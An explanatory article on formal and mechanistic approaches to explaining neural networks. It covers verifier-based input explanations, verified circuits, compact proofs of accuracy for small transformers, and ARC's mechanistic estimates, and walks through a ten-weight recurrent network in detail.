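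Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a network computes $y = \text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$ for $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that $y$ is never more than 1. Each term is at most 1, which only shows that $y$ is at most 2. So we split the problem into two cases. If $a \geq b$, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If $a < b$, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. Either way, $y$ is at most 1. This method is called branch and bound. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so in practice verifiers stop at a time limit.

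Such a proof is a formal explanation that assigns no meaning to any neuron, although users normally see only the resulting set of variables. Strictly, the proof applies to an idealised network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their numbers, so a verifier's result and the network's computed output can disagree for inputs very close to a boundary.

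### How large can the network be?

Finding the smallest sufficient set can be hard even in theory. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), it takes polynomial time for a perceptron, a single-layer network, because the variables can be ranked by importance and the top few tested. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For networks with several layers it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which experts believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed set means showing that no combination of the other variables' values changes the output. The procedure above finds a minimal set, which may not be the smallest, with only one query per variable, but each query is itself NP-hard.

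Marques-Silva objects that problems hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice, as they are for the logic solvers engineers use every day. This has held more for decision lists and random forests than for neural networks. For networks, researchers usually study an easier problem, where each freed variable can change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, test how well this approach scales. For a network with 20 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits, explanations contained an average of 71 of the 784 pixels. Their largest network has 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit and seven hours per colour photograph, and never found a counterexample. It kept an average of 452 pixels per digit only because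 the verifier ran out of time on them. Those pixels are sufficient, but how many are necessary is unknown.

To fix this, they leave such pixels free and mark them as unknown, which gives the verifier a larger region to search for counterexamples for the remaining pixels. Averaged over only three images, an explanation then had 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknown ones, and took 74 minutes. *FAME* (2026) is faster because it reasons about approximate ranges of values, and it gives the first explanations of this approximate kind for a residual network that classifies small photographs. Mistral's Large 4 has about 60,000 times as many weights as the largest network De Palma and colleagues tested.

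### Two networks with the same explanations

The function $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$ equals $(x_1 \vee x_3) \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$. One network could compute it with an "and" followed by an "or", and another with two "or"s followed by an "and". Their intermediate values and traces would differ. But the abductive and contrastive explanations for every input would be the same for both networks, and for a lookup table with eight rows, because their definitions refer only to the function $f$. An abductive explanation therefore contains no information about mechanism, so the question of explanatory faithfulness doesn't apply to it.

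Time limits complicate this slightly, because a verifier may prove a fact about one network but run out of time on another that computes the same function. It can then return different sets for the two networks. The difference shows which network is harder to analyse, but it doesn't show what the parts of either network do.

Some explanations of this type don't require the weights. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) consider sets of variables that are usually enough to fix the output, on average over a dataset. They prove that a minimal set can be found in polynomial time for any model, including one whose internals are hidden.

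A rejected loan applicant may not need to know what the model's parts mean, because the two kinds of explanation show which entries on the form were enough for the rejection and which would have to differ for the outcome to change. But neither shows how the model combined those entries.

### The inputs need meanings too

Each entry on a loan form means something on its own. A pixel also has a concrete interpretation, the brightness of one point, but 452 brightness values do not make a reason anyone would recognise. De Palma and colleagues themselves call such an explanation too large to be meaningful. They find the pixels with counterexamples more useful because these outline how one digit could turn into another.

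Words have meanings, but an explanation made of words can be long because it must hold "whatever the other variables are". In "the film was wonderful", the word "wonderful" doesn't guarantee a positive rating if the other words can become "nobody thought it". The explanation may then need most of the sentence, just to exclude texts that nobody would write. Marques-Silva accepts that unrealistic inputs are a problem, and describes work that infers which inputs are possible and ignores the rest.

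A different solution is to require only that the output stay the same with high probability. This gives smaller sets but makes them harder to find. In our example at (1, 1, 0), suppose free variables are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With nothing fixed, the output is 1 with probability 5/8. If we fix $x_3$ at 0, the probability falls to 1/4. Because fixing another variable can lower the probability, a single pass through the variables no longer guarantees a minimal set. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal set for one prediction under this requirement is NP-hard even for decision trees.

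### Verifying parts of the network

In 2026, researchers began to use verifiers to select parts of a network instead of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour when the other components are held at fixed values, such as zero. Earlier methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require that

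$$|f_C(z) - f(z)| \leq \delta$$

for every input $z$ within $\epsilon$ of the chosen images, where $f$ is the model's score for the correct class and $f_C$ is the circuit's. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and have a verifier bound the difference between the two scores. They then remove components one at a time, just as the earlier procedure freed input variables.

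The experiments used four small image networks, with around 100 circuits for each and three images per circuit. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in an image. The table compares circuits chosen by testing only the three images against circuits verified at every step.

| Task | Components in network | Size of tested circuit | Tested circuits within $\delta$ over the whole range | Size of verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
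|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (the output is one number) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits stay within $\delta$, as the method requires. A circuit that matches the model on a few images often fails on images that look identical to them, and adding a few components can prevent this. But the size of the gap depends on the test. When the digit circuits instead had to preserve at least half of the top class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the tested circuits passed.

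The guarantee also covers only tiny changes to three images, not digits or traffic signs in general. In the digit network, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size of a verified circuit from 16 neurons to 29, which is nearly the whole network.

Unlike an abductive explanation, a circuit can differ between two networks that compute the same function, so it contains some information about mechanism. How much is less clear, because a circuit need not be unique. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components, whose outputs the network combines with "exclusive or" ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The whole network computes $x_2$. One component, $v_1$, outputs $x_2$. Two others, $v_2 = x_1$ and $v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, together also give $x_2$. Both $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are minimal circuits, yet they have no component in common,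 so proving that either one is sufficient doesn't show that it is *the* mechanism.

The example also shows that removing one component at a time can miss a smaller faithful circuit. A third component, $v_3$, also outputs $x_1$, so $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is faithful because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel out. Removing either of them alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must also work when the components outside it take any values they could have on nearby inputs, provided that all combinations of those values are possible. Circuits the team found by setting the other components to zero met this stricter requirement only 38 to 58% of the time.

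*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit doesn't depend on the exact examples used to find it. The team reruns an existing search method on many random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if nearly all the runs include it. If each run drops 90% of the examples and more than 95% of runs must agree, their formula guarantees, with high confidence, that adding, deleting or replacing up to five examples won't change the decision about that component. Because the method requires repeated runs rather than proofs about the weights, it works on much larger models, including the language model GPT-2 Small. It doesn't prove that the circuit behaves like the model, so the team tests this by experiment.

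Proofs about language-model circuits currently require either a tiny model or heavy changes to a larger one. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 weights that chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket. For a model the size of GPT-2, Somani removed the normalisation steps and replaced attention heads with short programs that select tokens by explicit rules. In this rebuilt model, a circuit with three connections provably chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even after small changes to the final residual stream, but the proof does not apply to the original model. For the related bracket task, only a circuit with all 144 heads was exact.

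None of these guarantees includes an interpretation of the circuit's parts. For one photograph of a bird, Hadad and colleagues' verified circuit included a first-layer filter that the tested circuit lacked. They saw from its activations that it responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the disturbance to the image was, and suggested that it might help to stabilise the signal. The certificate would still be valid if this interpretation were wrong. The attention head in Somani's larger circuit does have a readable rule, but only because a program with that rule had replaced the original head.

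## Can a short proof about a network explain its performance?

The guarantees for verified circuits cover tiny changes to a few images. To prove how well a network performs on average, we have to account for every input it could receive. We could run the network on all of them and record every step, but the resulting proof would be enormous. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works lets us prove nearly as much with far less computation. They call a proof *compact* if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

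### A program and a theorem

The team trained small transformers on a task called Max-of-K, in which the model receives a list of K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Most experiments use lists of four numbers, the longest for which the team could run every input. Each transformer has a single attention head, no MLP, and a residual stream of 32 numbers per position. The team trained 151 transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of all lists.

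The aim was to prove a *lower bound* on accuracy, for example that a certain network is right on at least 95% of lists. Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads a network's weights and calculates a number. The other is a theorem, which the team proved by hand, that this number is never higher than the true accuracy:

$$C(M) \leq \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this type.}$$

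A program with this property is *sound*. The theorem covers badly trained networks too, for which $C$ simply returns a low number. If $C$ returns 0.95 for a particular set of weights, that run and the theorem together prove that the network is right on at least 95% of lists. (As with neural network verifiers, the theorem is about exact arithmetic, whereas the program rounds.)

The theorem is short compared with a list of all the steps that $C$ carries out, so the team measures a proof's length by the computation in $C$ and doesn't count the time people spend looking for the proof. Jason Gross, who led the project, told Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that compact proofs are quick to check but not easy to find.

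$C$ could return 0 for every network. This bound is always sound and takes almost no computation, but it is *vacuous*, since no accuracy is below 0. $C$ could instead run the network on all 17 million lists and return the exact accuracy. This brute-force proof takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. An intermediate proof runs the network on half the lists and counts the rest as wrong, which proves about half the accuracy with half the computation. Understanding the network should make it possible to prove a higher bound with the same amount of computation.

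### Using the structure of the weights

The team worked out how one network does the task, then confirmed the same pattern in the rest. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so in a list that contains 42 and 40, 42 gets about 12 times as much weight as 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

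The *cubic* proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, uses only a little of this. In the list (17, 42, 8, 23), the last number matters because the head works from the last position, and the largest number matters too. The team proved that if the network is right on simpler lists such as (17, 42, 17, 23) and (8, 42, 8, 23), which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must be right on the original list. Roughly, this holds because attention mixes its inputs in proportions that add up to one, so a mixture of distracting numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them would alone. The program can then check about 260,000 combinations of three numbers instead of 17 million lists. Whenever it can't establish that the network is right, it counts the answer as wrong.

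Proofs that take less computation also have to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. The team wrote 100 of these, bringing the total to 102 strategies with the brute-force and cubic proofs. Some of them use a fact about the head's attention scores, which form a 64 by 64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. In these networks all the rows are nearly the same, with scores that rise steadily from left to right. The table is therefore close to having *rank one*, which means that all its rows are multiples of one row. The program can reduce computation by working with that single row and a limit on the error.

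The table below gives the average results for five strategies, where $v$ is the number of possible tokens (64) and $d$ is the width of the residual stream (32). The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained.

| Strategy | Growth in cost | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
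| Sub-cubic | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with rank-one scores | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Most of this saving comes from a theorem about all one-layer transformers without MLPs. Like the argument from the causal mask, the theorem holds whatever the weights are. Gross told Filan that the only thing one needs to know about the trained network at this stage is that it gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

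The last three proofs use much more of what the team had learned, and their bounds are far looser. At this network size, they require about the same amount of computation. They differ in how quickly that computation would grow for larger networks, but all three include a $v^2d$ term because the team found no efficient way to check that the head copies correctly.

Some of the improvement in the bounds came from rearranging the calculation. Suppose a network's lead for the right answer is the sum of two parts, $y$ and $10 - y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The lead is always 10, but a program that finds the worst case of each part separately gets 0 for both, so its lower bound on the lead is 0. To reduce this problem, the team moved the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before looking for worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof gives a bound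 of only 35% for the same number of operations.

The strategies also work for longer lists. Brute force on lists of 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%. It proves 94.1% for lists of five and 91.4% for lists of ten.

### Do shorter proofs contain more understanding?

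Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding of the network. They measure understanding by counting a proof's *unexplained dimensions*, the separate numbers that the program must take as given because the proof contains no rule for them. The brute-force proof looks up 64 scores for each of $64^4$ lists, or $2^{30}$ numbers in total. The cubic proof breaks the network into a few small tables and looks up their about $2^{14}$ entries. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions.

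This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a program that looks up more numbers usually needs more operations, so the two measures are bound to be related to some extent. The team's examples are more convincing. They couldn't compress the part of the network that does the copying, and they don't fully understand how that part works. Conversely, they found that they could replace part of the network's calculation with its average over all possible last numbers without loosening the bound much, which showed that this part hardly depends on the last number. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no "qualitatively novel insights" about the network.

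The other finding is that more faithful interpretations give tighter bounds. The team compared the 151 networks using the same type of proof. Any table of numbers can be written as a sum of rank-one tables, and the *singular values* measure their sizes. In the attention-score table, the largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest, but this ratio varies between networks. The higher the ratio, the more accurate it is to treat the scores as rank one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, when the ratio is higher by 100, the bound is about two percentage points higher (as a share of the true accuracy), and the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between networks. The trend is weaker for most of the longer lists.

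Across different types of proof, however, more understanding goes with *looser* bounds, as the table shows. The team attributes this to shorter proofs leaving out more detail, some of which matters. A loose bound can therefore mean either that the interpretation is wrong or that the proof is very short, so we have to consider length and tightness together.

### Errors that add up

One of the proofs based on the rank-one description of the attention scores reaches only 32%, even though the description is very accurate. The difficulty is that the score table is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes a lot of computation, which the shortest proofs try to avoid. If the program simplifies each matrix separately instead, it has to put a limit on how the four small errors might combine.

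For example, suppose two lists each contain 100 errors, and every error is either 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern. Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives 100 products of 0.01 or −0.01. The positive and negative products mostly cancel, so their sum is typically around 0.1. But if the program tracks only the size of the errors, it has to allow for every product being positive, which would make the sum 1, ten times the typical value. A product of four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case is 1,000 times the typical one.

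Gross and colleagues call these *structureless* errors. The network's errors do mostly cancel out, but there may be no short reason why, and in that case the only way to prove it is to do the sums. For the attention scores, the limit the team could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

Filan asked why one shouldn't simply multiply the matrices. Gross replied that this would be feasible even in large networks if they contained only matrices. But when there are non-linear functions between the matrices, the program has to account for all the ways they can interact, which soon takes as much computation as running the network on every input. Another option is to give up on proof and estimate how large the errors typically are.

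Gross also compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would have to cover the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that could stop them. Interpretability researchers usually study only the equivalent of the growth processes. Their explanations may well be correct about those processes but still be of little use in a proof.

### Modular addition and groups

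Max-of-K networks have no MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that have one. These networks add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of how such networks work, but they could establish what the MLP does only by running it on every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the MLP calculates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the area is

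$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

where $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned (each a multiple of $2\pi/59$). The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The formula is exact for infinitely many neurons, but the network has 512. To bound the error, the team split off the linear part of the ReLU. The slope of the remaining curve is never more than 2, so the height of a neuron's rectangle is wrong by at most $2\delta$ at a distance $\delta$ from the point where the neuron samples the curve. These errors depend only on the positions and widths of the rectangles, so a single pass over the neurons gives an error bound that holds for all inputs.

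In the main network, this proves that the error is at most 48 to 70% of the area, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to not understanding how the network spaces its rectangles so that overestimates in some places cancel underestimates in others. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron fitted the basic pattern. The proof bounds the error of one layer, but does not yet bound the whole network's accuracy.

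In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their main networks take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and learn to predict the rearrangement that results from carrying out one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways.

The checking program in this study receives the network's weights together with an interpretation, written as a string of symbols that assigns each neuron a role in a certain algebraic structure. It then does the following:

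1. It builds an idealised network that fits the interpretation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer is ahead of its other scores. The structure is so symmetrical that one input is enough to settle this for all of them.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

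For example, if the idealised network scores the correct answer 5 points above the next-highest answer, and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also answer correctly.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. For most of the others it proved nothing. Many of these networks differed from the team's explanation in one of two specific ways, so a failed proof was often a correct sign that the team didn't understand the network. One of the earlier explanations, based on subsets called cosets, gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

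That 0% is not strong evidence against the earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues note that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound is much more informative, because the program is sound whatever string it receives. A false interpretation can lower the bound but can't make it exceed the true accuracy. Similarly, if someone suggests that 8,633 is 89 × 97, we can check the hint without trusting them or knowing how they found it.

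### How far has the method scaled?

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this as the main bottleneck and proposes using a *crosscoder* to avoid it. A crosscoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A single procedure could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on.

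The program would first calculate how well the model would perform if the crosscoder reproduced its activations perfectly. It would then limit the effect of the crosscoder's errors, layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can stretch distances, and $\eta_l$ is the new error that arises there. To save computation, the program would pass features through each layer separately instead of passing every input through. This works well only if features have little effect on one another, because any interaction between them adds to $\eta_l$.

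The main test was on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bound is vacuous for the whole model and non-vacuous only within a single MLP layer. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total input from features. The team raised this to 60% by penalising the other features while training the crosscoder, and the reconstructed activations stayed almost as accurate. The team has not yet worked out a full treatment of interactions in the attention layers.

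A proof of this kind might also not be compact. Gross told Filan in March 2025, when the project was at an early stage, that it might produce a proof no more compact than brute force. He did not expect useful compact proofs about large models as companies deploy them, except for proofs that run almost every input and merge a few nearly identical cases, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. He was more hopeful about models that developers have deliberately changed to make proofs easier.

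### Is the proof itself an explanation?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way of measuring interpretability.

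A compact proof can do more than bound a network's performance. Abductive explanations are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, whereas the bound from a compact proof depends on the weights. Gross gave the example of a network that always finds the largest number. "It computes the maximum" briefly describes what this network does, but not how. To prove that statement with little computation, we have to show how the weights produce the result.

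Such a proof would still explain why the network is so accurate, though it would not be a rewrite explanation in Tull and colleagues' sense, because many of its steps are about matrices that have no labels. We could remove every mention of "attending to larger numbers" from the Max-of-K proofs and keep only the statements that one table is nearly rank one, that its entries rise from left to right, and that another table has its largest entries on the diagonal. The program would run exactly as before. It needs the order of the 64 tokens, which is part of the task, but no interpretation of the head. The shorter proofs rely on structure in the weights and the role that each part plays in the calculation.

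People nevertheless found these proofs by interpreting the networks first. Gross told Filan that finding proofs of a reasonable size is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. The experiments support the weaker claim that one team's shorter proofs used more of the structure the team had discovered. None of these studies had a program search for short proofs without an interpretation to guide it, so they can't show that such a search would fail. Standard software can find a rank-one pattern in a table without anyone deciding what the pattern means. Training a crosscoder also finds features automatically, and the proposed proof would use them only as vectors. A language model wrote descriptions of the features in the 2026 experiments, but the proof doesn't use those descriptions.

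Gross wants proofs partly because of automated search. In a seminar talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said people would need formal proof to trust a system that discovers explanations automatically. An AI that labels neurons might produce labels that merely sound right, but if it had to produce a short, tight proof, the checking program would catch any mistake.

Filan worried that he might read a proof from such a system and "feel unenlightened at the end of it". Gross agreed that he might, but argued that a short enough proof would at least show that an explanation exists, which would then have to be translated from mathematics into terms a person can follow. He was optimistic about this as long as the proof was very short. But he also said that essentially all of the work in the existing proofs goes into limiting errors, and very little into describing the idealised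 network. A person reading a machine's proof would have to find the few lines that describe the idealised network, and couldn't locate them from the proof's length alone.

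## Can an estimate computed from the weights be an explanation?

Most of the computation in a compact proof goes into bounding errors that largely cancel out. Estimating their combined effect instead takes less computation and is often more accurate, but it gives no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is willing to give up the guarantee. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) equates explaining a trained model with producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Such an estimate is made by reasoning from the model's structure instead of generalising from its results on a sample of inputs. In its own examples, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

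ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". "Ambitious" refers to a dispute among researchers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. ARC still wants to use all the structure in a model, but it doesn't expect people to understand the result. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations written in a formal language. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate.

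### Deduction without proof

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones.

Suppose a function outputs 0 or 1 for each of the roughly one million 20-bit strings, and a rough first analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 strings and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator has to put it at about 100 in a million, because the runs change its estimate only for those 100 strings. It would be perverse if the estimator had to stop there, but ARC believes that a function that always outputs 1 does so for some reason that can be stated briefly. Sampling only shows that such a reason must exist, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has the reason itself.

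Mechanistic reasoning can include unproven steps. In one of ARC's examples, we want to know whether the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. We can presume that both scores are equally common and that the scores of different numbers are independent. The estimated average then starts at 0, and each number we check changes it by only about a billionth.

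The true average is very close to 0. A nineteenth-century mathematician could have made this estimate but, as ARC notes, could not have proved either presumption. Similarly, we can presume that a network's small errors cancel until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

ARC's practical motive is to estimate the chance of rare disasters. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a chance of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. We would need around $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this by sampling whole outputs, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions separately. However, if the conditions were related in a way the analysis missed, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a trillion, an error that a compact proof can't make.

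### Two ways to grade an estimate

Mechanistic estimates can also be worthless. If a model has to choose among ten positions, we can deduce an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If we run a model on $N$ random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is $v/N$, where $v$ is the variance of a single result. For a model that is right 95% of the time, $v$ is 0.95 × 0.05, so with 10,000 runs we are typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs should be at least as accurate. Because a single estimate can be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the model, made by adding noise to the weights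 or retraining with different random seeds.

The other test, *surprise accounting*, measures how many coincidences an explanation leaves us with. An event with probability $2^{-b}$ carries $b$ bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten bits. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first part counts the checks we made while computing the estimate whose results we had no reason to expect. The second measures how surprising the model's accuracy still is once we have the estimate. Suppose an explanation relies on 20 weights all being positive. Checking them one at a time adds 20 bits to the first part. If we can show that the sign of one weight determines the other signs, we add only one bit.

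ARC says we fully understand a model if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected it. If only one in $2^b$ untrained networks would do as well by chance, training has supplied roughly $b$ bits. An explanation with more total surprise than this probably treats several effects of one cause as separate coincidences.

### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo is a collection of small trained networks on which ARC invites people to try their methods. The ones it has studied most are recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and pick out the position of the second largest. The smallest reads only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to find the smaller one. Its state $h$ consists of two neurons, which start at 0, and it updates them after each number:

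$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W_{hh} h_t + W_{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W_{oh} h_2.$$

The position with the higher score is the answer. The three matrices contain two, four and four weights. ARC also made a version by hand, with

$$W_{hi} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

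On the input (1, 2), the first number gives (1, −1), which ReLU turns into the state (1, 0). The update then adds (−1, 1) from the old state to (2, −2) from the new number. The sum is (1, −1), which ReLU again turns into (1, 0). The scores are 1 and −1, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. On (2, 1), the state is first (2, 0) and then (0, 1). The scores are −1 and 1, so the network correctly picks the second position.

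It is right on every pair of unequal numbers. Whatever the signs of the inputs, the final state is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. Since $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$, the scores are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. We showed this without interpreting the two neurons, although the result suggests that each holds the amount by which one number exceeds the other.

The trained network is slightly less accurate. On numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, it makes about one mistake in 13,000. We can deduce this from its weights:

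1. Rescale the two neurons so that their input weights are 1 and −1, and adjust the other weights to compensate. The network still computes the same function.
2. Subtract the first score from the second. The difference is $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges.
3. In four of the wedges only one neuron is active at the end, and the network is always right.
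4. In the other two, both neurons are active. These wedges contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the answer should switch. The network switches where $a_0 x_0 = a_1 x_1$, so it is exactly right only if $a_0 = a_1$. In fact the two coefficients differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

The network therefore makes mistakes only in the thin gap between a line of slope 1 and a line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048. Near slope 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the gap is 1/4,096 of a radian wide. There is one such gap on each side of the origin, which makes 1/2,048 in total. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate is

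$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This takes only a handful of operations, where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in $W_{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one active neuron
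- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients match to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of the two remaining wedges, at 11 bits each

Rescaling adds nothing because it works for any weights, and the estimate is nearly exact, so hardly any surprise is left over. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding. But it gives only an upper limit on the bits training supplied, the number needed to store the weights, so half of the comparison is a matter of judgement.

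### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every wedge works for a network with ten weights, but the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The table shows ARC's progress on two larger networks of the same type.

| Weights | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | Does ARC's estimate match sampling? | Full understanding? | Accuracy of handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Does far better | Plausibly | 100% |
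| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate yet | No | 99% |

For the network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat several regions as one. They produced two estimates, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation.

ARC began to look for meanings in the network with 432 weights, which has 16 neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. After rescaling, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous values at each step, and neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or 0 if the result is negative. If the sequence begins 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). The two values add up to 3, 3 and 5, so their sum tracks the largest number so far.

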